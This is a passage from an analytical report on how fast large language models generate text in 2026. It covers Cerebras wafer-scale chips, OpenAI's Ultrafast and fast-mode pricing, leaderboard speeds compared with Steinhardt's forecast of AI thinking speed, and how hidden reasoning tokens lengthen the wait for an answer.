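| October 2026 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Cerebras CS-4 | 2,100 to 2,500 | 252 to 300 | Cerebras, reported by Hart |

A model's total size is a poor guide to its speed. Maverick is nearly six times as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion parameters per token. Cerebras ran Maverick more than five times as fast as Llama 3.1 70B, though nine months of software improvements probably contributed. Maverick's low number of active parameters also helps explain how eight Nvidia GPUs reached almost exactly 125 times human speed in May 2025, without any special chip. That was a demonstration on one machine, not the speed of an ordinary service.

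Kimi K2.6 is harder to run quickly because it uses nearly twice as many weights for each token and its full set of weights is spread over many wafers. Cerebras still ran it at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs. Part of that speed comes from speculative decoding rather than from the hardware.

### OpenAI's Ultrafast service

The fastest published speed for a leading closed model comes from Ultrafast, a service that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for a small group of customers. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model. OpenAI also says the service runs at up to 14 times standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

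Cerebras says it runs the same weights at the same precision and with the same context settings as the standard service. If so, the speed does not come from serving a reduced version of the model. Xie and colleagues had expected OpenAI to save memory by limiting inputs to 256,000 tokens instead of the full million. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol hasta 14 veces* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not explain how it measured the speed, and that outsiders cannot tell how many requests reach the maximum speed.

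On 29 September, OpenAI extended Ultrafast to newer models at much lower speeds. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports 300 tokens a second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get the new service. Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) reports up to 350 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither outlet identifies the chips. The lower speeds could be due to larger models, different hardware or more users on each machine.

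### The CS-4 and its successors

Cerebras announced its newest system, the CS-4, on 18 August 2026. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites The Register's conclusion that the CS-4 runs the existing chip at twice the clock speed, about 2.8 gigahertz instead of 1.4. This doubles the memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed but leaves memory capacity at 44 gigabytes. Transfers between wafers take 3 microseconds through a network switch, or 2 over a direct link.

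Cerebras (2026) advertises speeds up to 30 times those of GPU systems. According to The Next Web, the comparison uses only one model, gpt-oss-120b, and GPU systems that the company does not name. Cerebras also says the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens a second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters, a figure it says it extrapolated from internal tests.

The time spent on transfers between wafers would not alone prevent a speed of 1,000 tokens per second. At half a byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 114 wafers. If each transfer took 2 microseconds, the transfers would take a total of 0.23 milliseconds per token, leaving more than three-quarters of the available millisecond. But 114 wafers would fill 38 racks and draw about 5 megawatts. These figures exclude the memory needed for users' caches.

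Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to approach 4,000 tokens a second on frontier models, up from 2,000 on the older CS-3. The 2,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the 981 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6 or the 750 that OpenAI claims for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling those two speeds would give 1,500 to 2,000 tokens a second, which is still 180 to 235 times the human thinking rate, but a full doubling is unlikely because the delays between wafers have not all halved.

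Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a 2027 target of up to 5,000 tokens a second on the largest models and 10,000 on smaller ones such as Gemma 4 31B. The CS-5, which has a new chip, would provide these speeds. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that the company aims to release the CS-5 in summer 2027 and is still increasing production of the CS-4. The target for the largest models is well above the limits of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second that Davies and colleagues calculated for future hardware, but their calculation did not include speculative decoding.

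### What the speed costs

SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than the memory GPUs use. One Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, more than six times as much as an entire wafer. Xie and colleagues calculate that the price of 24 CS-3 systems would buy five Nvidia racks. The wafers would hold about 1 terabyte in total, compared with about 100 terabytes for the racks. With more room for KV caches, the racks could serve many more people at once, each at a lower speed.

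Long inputs make the shortage worse. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of about 96,000 tokens. Almost half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the limit on Cerebras's public service at the time. In their later article, they estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 systems just to run with a million-token context. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 systems, which would cost more than $20 million and use about a megawatt of power.

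The wafer costs about $20,000 to make, out of about $450,000 in parts for a CS-3 and its attached cache server. Much of the rest pays for custom equipment to deliver 25 kilowatts to one piece of silicon and remove the heat. The cooling water has to arrive at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks can use water as warm as 45°C and often don't need chillers.

Better manufacturing is unlikely to solve the memory problem, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's first wafer held 18 gigabytes and its second 40, but its third, made with a newer process, held only 44. The company plans to stack another kind of memory on top of the wafer in the CS-6, the system after next. This would add capacity, but no one has yet bonded a whole working wafer to another in this way for a commercial product.

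Cerebras claims that a CS-4 installation produces up to ten times more output per watt than the CS-3, while Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best. They may be comparing different equipment. Xie and colleagues compare the wafers, and the CS-4's wafer does twice the work of the CS-3's for nearly twice the power. Cerebras's figure is based partly on projections and seems to cover the CS-4 working with separate machines that process the prompts.

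Customers do not necessarily pay in proportion. James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, told VentureBeat that the company's public prices were in the middle to upper part of the range for GPU services. But Cerebras offered Kimi K2.6 only to business customers and set no public price. Wang said capacity was short and that running such a large model prevented Cerebras from offering several others at the same time. OpenAI likewise chooses who can use GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, and its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says capacity is limited.

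An operator also has to decide how much fast capacity to buy before knowing how many people will want it. Shan and colleagues argue that this gives GPUs a large advantage, because software can switch them between prompt processing, ordinary generation and fast generation from hour to hour. An operator that buys specialised chips and misjudges demand will either have expensive machines standing idle or turn away the customers who pay most.

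A joint design from Cerebras and Nvidia removes part of this risk. Nvidia's racks process the prompts, and Cerebras's wafers generate the replies. If demand changes, the operator can give the GPUs other work, but the number of wafers stays fixed.

### Whether GPUs can serve the same market

Shan and colleagues conclude that most buyers need a fast service, which does not have to run on specialised hardware. Xiaomi and Z.ai, for example, run their fast services on the kind of GPUs they already owned, using software called TileRT. Its main idea, planning the work in advance, comes from specialised chips.

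This is a good argument for customers satisfied with a few hundred tokens a second, but it depends on TileRT becoming able to serve more users at once. At one request per eight GPUs, a hundred simultaneous fast users would need 800 GPUs. Flexible capacity is less valuable if each fast user takes up so much of it. Like TileRT, specialised chips need separate engineering for each new model design.

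Shan and colleagues concede that specialised hardware still has a higher maximum speed. Software, they write, "can approach the HBM roofline, but it cannot raise it." Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token. Eight B200s read 64 terabytes a second, so they can read the model's 140 gigabytes of weights at most 457 times a second. Smaller weights and speculative decoding would speed up generation, but a wafer-scale chip could use them too.

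### How close to 125 times

Small models on special hardware passed Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed (about 1,040 tokens a second) in 2024, and by May 2025 the 400-billion-parameter Maverick ran at more than twice that speed. The fastest independently measured speed for a trillion-parameter model is 981 tokens a second, by Kimi K2.6, about 6% below Steinhardt's figure. The highest speed reported for a leading closed model is 750 tokens a second, about 28% below it, which is OpenAI's own maximum figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, which has since replaced Sol as OpenAI's flagship, runs at 300 tokens a second.

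Cerebras got this close by spreading each matrix over a great many processors with their own memory, all on one piece of silicon. Steinhardt's method was to spread each matrix over more of the existing chips, which fails on GPUs because of the time the chips take to exchange data. Cerebras's processors still have to exchange data, but each exchange takes much less time.

Under Steinhardt's rule, a sixfold gain in speed should raise the cost per token about 2.4 times. But OpenAI charges six times its standard API price for GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast, according to Exame, and Mynavi News reports that it is up to six times faster in the API. The price includes whatever premium customers will pay for speed, so OpenAI's own cost may be lower.

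## The speeds users get, set against the forecast

Few people use models that run on wafer-sized chips. Most use an ordinary app or a standard developer account, where the provider batches many users' requests together to keep costs down. These services are also the fairest comparison for Steinhardt's median forecast, because he assumed that operators would run their chips for maximum throughput.

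Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists generation speeds for most leading models. The table gives its figures for early November 2026, with each model's best score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. The speed ranges cover different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Tokens per second | Human multiple |
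|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 89–99 | 11–12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 77–94 | 9–11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | 50–67 | 6–8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | 56–74 | 7–9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 55 | 94–139 | 11–17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 50 | 54–70 | 6–8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | 171 | 21 |
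| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 35 | 60–75 | 7–9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | 165–184 | 20–22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 23 | 81–86 | 10 |

Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) rates slightly above Carbon.

Almost all of these models run faster than 42 tokens a second, Steinhardt's median forecast of 5 times human speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is slower, and two other large Chinese models are just below that speed, with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 38 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 41.

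GPT-6 Astra's lead over the forecast median depends on how many tokens are assumed per word. At 2 tokens per word, the median is 63 tokens a second, and Astra passes it only at its highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon still pass it.

The fastest models on the leaderboard are Celeris-1, at 1,581 tokens a second (190 times human speed), and Mercury 2.5, at 1,178 (141 times). Artificial Analysis gives neither an Intelligence Index score, so their speeds are little evidence of how fast leading models run, as was true of the smallest Pythia models' speeds in 2023.

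### What the speed figure measures

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists output speed separately from the time a user waits for the answer to begin. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra began its answer after 348.3 seconds and finished after 355.7. Generating 500 tokens at the listed speed of 67 tokens a second would take about the same 7.4 seconds. The times for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 also fit a 500-token answer.

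Output speed is therefore the rate at which the answer arrives once it has started, excluding the nearly six minutes before that. McKinney's 2023 measurements also excluded the initial delay, so the two sets of figures are broadly comparable.

Each figure is a service's speed at a particular time. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* put Astra at 45 to 52 tokens a second. By early November all five effort settings were faster, and the highest had risen from 52 to 67. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a little below the 81 to 86 on the leaderboard.

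Speeds also differ between settings of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 generates 139 tokens a second at its highest setting and 94 at medium. Speculative decoding may partly explain the difference, since drafters tend to predict tokens more accurately as a long reply goes on, but Anthropic could also be running the settings on different machines.

Some models have slowed down after release. Fabien Roger's tracker, which recorded GPT-4 getting faster in 2023, showed a November 2023 version of GPT-4 falling from about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after launch to about 1,200 later, or from 6 to 2.4 in human multiples. A version of GPT-3.5 from the same month fell from about 6,000 to 3,000. This may happen because a new model has few users in each batch at first and many more once customers have switched to it. Astra, however, has become faster since September.

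When several companies run the same open model, speed can depend more on the provider than on the date. According to the vLLM project, the cloud company DigitalOcean ran DeepSeek V3.2 at up to 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times the speed most other providers reported. DigitalOcean was using vLLM's serving software, so the project had reason to publicise the result.

Demand also varies over the day. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4 Pro during seven busy hours as it does the rest of the time. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more consistent speeds at busy times to customers who pay extra. OpenAI's *Fast mode* advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If their traffic grows faster, OpenAI may process some of their requests at standard speed and charge the standard price.

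### The standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI has not published a standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate of 54 tokens a second, or 6.4 times human speed, comes from dividing the maximum speed OpenAI gave for Ultrafast, 750 tokens a second, by the maximum speedup it gave, 14-fold.

Dividing one maximum by the other gives the standard speed only if both describe the same requests, which OpenAI does not claim. If the 14-fold gain was measured at a busy time, when the standard service was slow, the usual standard speed would be higher than 54.

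Other figures suggest the estimate is about right. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, compared Ultrafast with speeds measured by Artificial Analysis and found it 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's fast mode. If she used Ultrafast's full speed of 750 tokens a second, those models ran at about 68 and 150. Er wrote for Cerebras, which supplies the chips for Ultrafast, but her implied speed for Fable 5 is within the range Artificial Analysis later measured for Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.6 Sol, runs at 56 to 74 tokens a second on its standard service.

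### What fast modes cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell faster versions of their ordinary services. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The prices for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 come from AI Model Matrix's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Fast)* and, for long inputs, from Willison (2026).

| Service | Input | Output | Fast price relative to standard |
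|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 4 | 20 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Batch or Flex | 5 | 25 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 10 | 50 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 5 | 25 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 30 | 150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode, over 200,000 input tokens | 60 | 225 | 6 |

OpenAI says Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times standard speed, which would be about 135 tokens a second from a standard speed of 54. OpenAI sold this service as Priority processing until 30 July, when it changed the name and made Sol faster. Some business customers can receive credits if GPT-5.6 Sol misses its speed targets, but OpenAI gives no such guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode.

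Ultrafast costs even more, at six times the standard price for GPT-6.1 Sol. The advertised 350 tokens a second is 4.7 to 6.3 times the standard speeds that Artificial Analysis measured, so OpenAI's claim of up to six times the speed is plausible.

### The scorecard

The next table compares the speeds of ordinary services, paid fast modes and special hardware with the four speeds in Steinhardt's forecast: the 25th percentile (0.5 times human speed), the median (5), the 75th percentile (20) and the high-speed option (125). The Fast mode speeds are the estimates above, and the Ultrafast speeds are OpenAI's maximums.

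| Service | Tokens per second | Human multiple | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 | 6–8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary: Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 | 9–11 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary: Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 | 11–12 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paid: GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | About 135 | 16 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paid: Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | 18 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
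| Paid: GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 300 | 36 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special hardware: GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special hardware: Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 118 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special hardware: Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras | 2,522 | 303 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

About four years early, the best models have passed the forecast's median on their ordinary services, and OpenAI's customers can pay for speeds above the 75th percentile. The fastest speeds for leading closed models remain below the forecast's high-speed option of 125 times human speed. At 2 tokens per word, the 75th percentile would be 253 tokens a second and the high-speed option about 1,580. Only one result in the table would change: GPT-6 Astra's ordinary service would pass the median only at its highest setting.

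The speed in 2030 is still uncertain, because companies could replace today's models with larger, slower ones and because the trend so far depends heavily on the starting date. GPT-4 generated 8.2 tokens a second in April 2023. GPT-6 Astra generates 50 to 67, which is six to eight times as fast, and another rise of that size by 2030 would give roughly 35 to 65 times human speed, well above Steinhardt's 75th percentile. But the November 2023 version of GPT-4 briefly reached 50 tokens a second. From that starting point, the speed of OpenAI's best model has risen by at most a third in three years, and a forecast that continued this trend would stay close to Steinhardt's median.

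The result may also depend on which model is compared with the forecast. Muse Wonder and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already run at about 20 times human speed on ordinary services, but both score well below the leaders on the Intelligence Index. Steinhardt described GPT2030 by the skills he expected of that year's large models, so the best general model on its ordinary service seems the right one to compare. However, the distinction between ordinary and fast service could become unclear if a company cut the price of its fast mode and made it the default.

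### Why ordinary services are slower than the hardware allows

The same models have run much faster in tests. Artificial Analysis lists Llama 4 Maverick at 57 tokens a second, but eight Nvidia GPUs ran it at 1,038 in the 2025 demonstration. Gemma 4 31B is listed at 61 without reasoning, while Google's researchers got 230 for a single user on two H100s. Google's higher speed can't be due to better chips, because the H100 dates from 2022.

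Model size, particularly the number of parameters a model uses for each token, explains some of the low speeds. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B A10B, which uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token, runs at 128 to 140 tokens a second. Qwen3.5 397B A17B uses 17 billion and runs at 59. Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion and runs at 39. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, is about half as fast as DeepSeek's Flash model. Providers have used part of the gain from better chips and software to run bigger models.

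Qwen3.5 4B has only 4 billion parameters but generates just 42 or 43 tokens a second. An H100 could read its weights, at two bytes each, about 400 times a second. The low speed must therefore come from the way its provider runs it, not from its size.

Batching is the most likely explanation. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that guaranteeing each user about 20 tokens a second reduced throughput by 60% to 80%, and that guaranteeing around 50 reduced it by 85% to 93%. Newer chips can reach those speeds with larger batches, but a provider still loses throughput whenever it increases speed.

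Lian and colleagues also measured the overhead of keeping replies responsive. Serving systems often split a long prompt into pieces and generate tokens for other users in between, so that those users' replies don't stall. This makes the chips read the model's weights more often. The researchers ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight Nvidia H20 chips, with simulated coding and tool-using agents that sent each request as soon as the previous one finished.

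With inputs of about 64,000 tokens, splitting prompts into pieces of 512 tokens cut output from 5,130 tokens a second to 2,050. With 8,000-token inputs, it cut output by only 15%. Pieces of 8,192 tokens, a more typical size, reduced throughput by 17% for the agents at the longest inputs, but by about 2% for simulated human users, who paused between requests.

Providers set many of these responsiveness targets for people reading along. Lian and colleagues give the usual target as 10 to 20 tokens a second, fast enough to stay ahead of a reader. Leading services now run at several times that speed, so reading speed no longer determines how fast they generate text. But the old target helps explain why providers built their systems around large batches. A service that needed only 20 tokens a second had little reason to give up throughput to reach 200.

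Software agents can be a reason to generate text either faster or more slowly. They can use text much faster than people read it, but Lian and colleagues point out that agents don't need text to arrive quickly enough for comfortable reading, and argue that providers should drop the speed targets for such work and produce more tokens in total. This makes sense for a company that runs hundreds of agents at once and cares only when the whole job finishes, but it doesn't help a programmer waiting for one agent to complete a long chain of steps.

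### Whether faster text is worth paying for

Steinhardt expected the practical benefits of going faster to start diminishing at around 5 times human speed. Standard services already run faster than that, so demand for the fast modes is a test of whether customers want even more speed.

Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol is worth buying if saving an hour is worth more than roughly $6.40 to the customer. At the standard 54 tokens a second, a reply of 10,000 tokens takes about 187 seconds and costs 20 cents for the output. In Fast mode, it would take 75 seconds at best and cost 40 cents, so the customer would pay an extra 20 cents to save 112 seconds. Long inputs raise the price per hour saved because Fast mode doubles their price too, and time spent on tools or external systems reduces the saving. Still, the price is low compared with the hourly cost of a software engineer who has nothing else to do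 while waiting.

Ultrafast is for more urgent work. Engineers at OpenAI use it to read logs and test explanations during an outage. The company's researchers usually start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and it expects faster replies to allow several rounds in one working day. These examples come from OpenAI, which sells the service and does not report how much time either group saved. OpenAI has also agreed to buy more fast capacity from Cerebras. Diario TI reports that the agreement, announced in January 2026, covers 750 megawatts in stages up to 2028.

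Steinhardt was therefore wrong if he meant that few customers would pay for more than 5 times human speed. He may still be right in the weaker sense that the benefits diminish beyond that speed, since diminished benefits can still be worth paying for. OpenAI also sells Astra at half price through Batch and Flex, which suit work that can wait. One customer may pay $100 for a million output tokens to get them quickly, while another pays $25 and waits. The point at which more speed stops being worthwhile depends on the work, and these prices show no threshold at 5 times human speed.

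### Barnett's trade-off between speed and quality

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, gave a different reason to expect modest speeds. In an online discussion when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, he argued that developers have to choose between thinking speed and thinking quality. He saw no basic reason why the best choice would be a mind far faster than a human's. Many people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it was slower, which he took as part of a broad trend towards something like human speed.

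Another participant replied that this would no longer hold in a period of explosive growth. If the economy doubled every few weeks, people or machines would have to design and build physical structures extremely quickly, which would require much faster thinking. When Barnett asked for a prediction they could check sooner, the participant predicted that people would strongly prefer faster models for various uses, including models much faster than humans, and would often choose speed over quality.

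Barnett accepted this for some uses, such as arithmetic, which computers already do far faster than people. His claim concerned complex decisions, such as those of a chief executive, where a better answer is worth a longer wait. He guessed that AI systems doing this work would settle within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed, and that some might be slower than people. He argued that the outcome would depend on how much quality a developer has to give up for more speed, not on how close the systems are to a physical speed limit.

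The trend he described has since reversed. GPT-4 ran at about human speed in April 2023, and the leading models now run at 6 to 12 times that on ordinary services. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score in the November table and is faster than most of its rivals, so better models are not always slower.

The trade-off is easier to see within one company's range. Claude Opus 5.5 generates 77 to 94 tokens a second, Sonnet 5.5 94 to 139, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 156 to 235, while their best scores are 59, 55 and 36 respectively. OpenAI presents Ultrafast as a way to get speed without giving up intelligence, which is true for a customer choosing between two versions of the same model. But the more capable GPT-6 Astra is less than half as fast on Ultrafast as GPT-5.6 Sol, though different hardware may be part of the reason.

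Barnett's numerical guess has held up so far, since even the fastest service for a leading closed model, at 90 times human speed, is within a factor of 100. But his range is so wide that most plausible outcomes would fit it, and he meant it for a time when AI systems do most important work. The other participant's main argument also concerns conditions that do not yet exist. The near-term prediction that people would want much faster models has largely come true, as companies now charge extra for them. How often customers choose speed over quality is harder to tell.

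At OpenAI's August and September prices, customers had a fairly direct choice between speed and capability. GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode cost $40 per million output tokens and generated perhaps 135 tokens a second. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 and generated about 50 tokens a second, but scored 6 points higher on the Intelligence Index at the time. If most customers choosing between them picked Astra, that would support Barnett's view of what people value, even though models have become much faster than he seemed to expect.

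## Hidden reasoning and the wait for an answer

GPT-6 Astra generates 67 tokens a second at its highest effort setting, but its answer begins almost six minutes after the user sends the request. The model spends most of that time writing text the user never sees. Astra thinks at 8 times human speed if those hidden tokens count as thinking, but it delivers text at about a sixth of human speed if only the answer counts.

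### What a model writes before it answers

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in late 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, breaking it into steps, trying different approaches and correcting mistakes. Each reasoning token takes a forward pass, just like an answer token, and the model can draw on all of its reasoning when it writes the answer. Newer models can also return to reasoning after using a tool or writing part of the reply.

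According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI keeps the reasoning text private, but developers can request a summary and see the number of reasoning tokens in a usage record. In one of the guide's examples, the model generated 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. Together AI, which sells access to open models, returns the full reasoning in a separate field from the answer.

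OpenAI charges the same price for reasoning tokens as for answer tokens. In an example on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a 300-token answer with 3,000 reasoning tokens is billed as about 3,300 output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, that is 16.5 cents, including 15 cents for the hidden reasoning. If the model reaches its token limit first, a customer can pay for reasoning and get no answer. OpenAI therefore recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at the start.

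The effort settings for OpenAI's models run from "none", for uses such as voice assistants, up to "xhigh", for jobs such as security reviews that can run unattended. The setting is only a guide, because the model also writes more for harder questions. When Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra through its Intelligence Index in September, the average task cost $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at the highest. Some other companies let developers set a limit in tokens instead of an effort level.

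In 2023, Steinhardt wrote that models could produce only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and their output got worse. At his rate of 500 tokens a minute, 3,000 tokens is six minutes of human thought. That limit has clearly risen, although a long reply doesn't prove that its last 50,000 tokens were useful. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's speed tests allow up to 65,536 tokens per reply, or 128,000 for services whose models often reason longer. The higher figure is more than four hours of thought at Steinhardt's rate. His guess for 2030 was several days of human-equivalent work without a reset, which comes to about 240,000 tokens for each eight-hour day.

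### Answer speed

Answer speed is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the response time, the full wait from sending the request to receiving the last word. If a model writes *H* hidden tokens and *A* answer tokens at a generation speed of *s*, and takes *t* seconds to process the input, then

$$\text{answer speed} = \frac{A}{t + (H + A)/s}$$

If a model writes 5,000 hidden tokens and then a 500-token answer, the user waits for all 5,500 tokens but receives only 500. At 54 tokens a second, the estimated standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, this takes 102 seconds. The user receives an average of 4.9 tokens a second, which is 0.6 times the human thinking rate. At Ultrafast's maximum of 750 tokens a second, the wait is 7 seconds and the user receives tokens at 8 times the human thinking rate. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of reasoning, leaving out the time the model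 takes to process the input.

| Hidden tokens before a 500-token answer | Wait at 54 tokens a second | Human multiple | Wait at 750 tokens a second | Human multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 s | 6.5 | 0.7 s | 90 |
| 500 | 19 s | 3.2 | 1.3 s | 45 |
| 5,000 | 102 s | 0.6 | 7 s | 8 |
| 50,000 | 16 min | 0.06 | 67 s | 0.9 |

With short inputs, a model that generates text at 6.5 times human speed produces its answer at less than human speed if it writes more than 5.5 hidden tokens for each answer token. For a model at 90 times human speed, the threshold is 89 hidden tokens.

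Steinhardt's speeds look much harder to reach by this measure. If a model generates ten hidden tokens for each answer token, it needs to generate about 460 tokens a second to deliver answers at 5 times human speed. It would need about 11,500 tokens a second to reach 125 times human speed, which is more than Cerebras's 2027 target for small models.

Answer speed is also flawed, because it can be raised by making answers longer. If the model in the example padded its answer to 1,000 tokens, the user would wait 111 seconds instead of 102, but the multiple would rise from 0.6 to 1.1. This is a risk when comparing models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a recurring concern that training on people's preferences favours longer replies even when the extra text doesn't make them more correct or helpful. A fair comparison needs answers of the same length, or at least answers that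 accomplish the same task.

### The test of Kimi K2.6

In May 2026, Cerebras (2026) published response times for Kimi K2.6 and credited the measurements to Artificial Analysis. With a 10,000-token input, a 500-token answer took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras's chips and 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service. Both times include input processing and hidden reasoning. That is 89 and 3.1 answer tokens a second, or 10.7 and 0.37 times human speed. The model's generation speed on Cerebras was 118 times human speed, so the answer arrived at less than a tenth of the generation speed.

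Artificial Analysis calculated the response times for these two replies instead of measuring them, as it did until November. It averaged the number of reasoning tokens each model used on 60 prompts, ranging from personal questions to coding and competition mathematics. It then divided that average by the model's generation speed and added the time for the input and for 500 answer tokens, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*.

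Later figures imply that the calculation assumed about 4,450 hidden tokens, or nearly nine for each answer token. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析* lists 53.3 seconds of reasoning at 83.5 tokens a second on Kimi's own service in late October, and the figures for the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave give the same token count. At 981 tokens a second, those tokens and the answer would take 5.0 seconds. With about half a second for the input, that matches Cerebras's 5.6 seconds.

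| Kimi K2.6 service | Date (2026) | Reasoning | Response time | Answer tokens per second | Human multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 6 May | On | 5.6 s | 89 | 10.7 |
| Kimi | 6 May | On | 163.7 s | 3.1 | 0.37 |
| Nebius | Late October | On | 20.1 s | 25 | 3.0 |
| Kimi | Late October | On | 62.0 s | 8.1 | 0.97 |
| SiliconFlow | Late October | On | 176.1 s | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Kimi | Late September | Off | 11.3 s | 44 | 5.3 |

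The 29-fold gap in the May test was partly due to Kimi's service being slow that day. A response time of 163.7 seconds implies that it was running at only about 30 tokens a second. Five days later, an Artificial Analysis chart that CoreWeave (2026) reproduced put the speed at 48 tokens a second, which would have cut the wait to about 106 seconds. By late October the wait was down to 62 seconds, 11 times Cerebras's response time in May. Cerebras also ran its test on a private service, which may have had fewer users sharing the hardware. Its lead was still large, as VentureBeat reports that the nearest competitor in May took more than six times as long.

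The last row of the table shows most directly how much reasoning slows the delivery of an answer. With reasoning switched off, Kimi's own service delivered its answer at 5.3 times human speed, almost exactly Steinhardt's median. A month later, with reasoning on, the same service only just matched human speed, even though it generated text faster.

Artificial Analysis has timed each request since 3 November, and these direct measurements confirm that reasoning accounts for much of the wait. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* lists a wait of 98 seconds for the first word of the answer with reasoning and 6 seconds without, both on Kimi's own service. These times cannot be compared with the October ones, because the firm now averages over a wider range of work, including inputs of about 100,000 tokens and tasks with many turns.

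GPT-6 Astra took 355.7 seconds to answer, which works out at 1.4 tokens a second, or 0.17 times human speed. If Artificial Analysis calculated the wait by its older method, Astra averaged around 23,000 hidden tokens per prompt at its highest setting, five times as many as Kimi K2.6.

### How many tokens a task takes

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. Reasoning was one cause, because developers found that they could improve a model by training it to make good use of more text. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the researcher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees with him that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes models better at hard tasks largely in this way. Such tasks often take more steps, and the training does not seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass. New versions can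 therefore generate more text than the ones they replace. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 uses significantly more tokens than K2.5.

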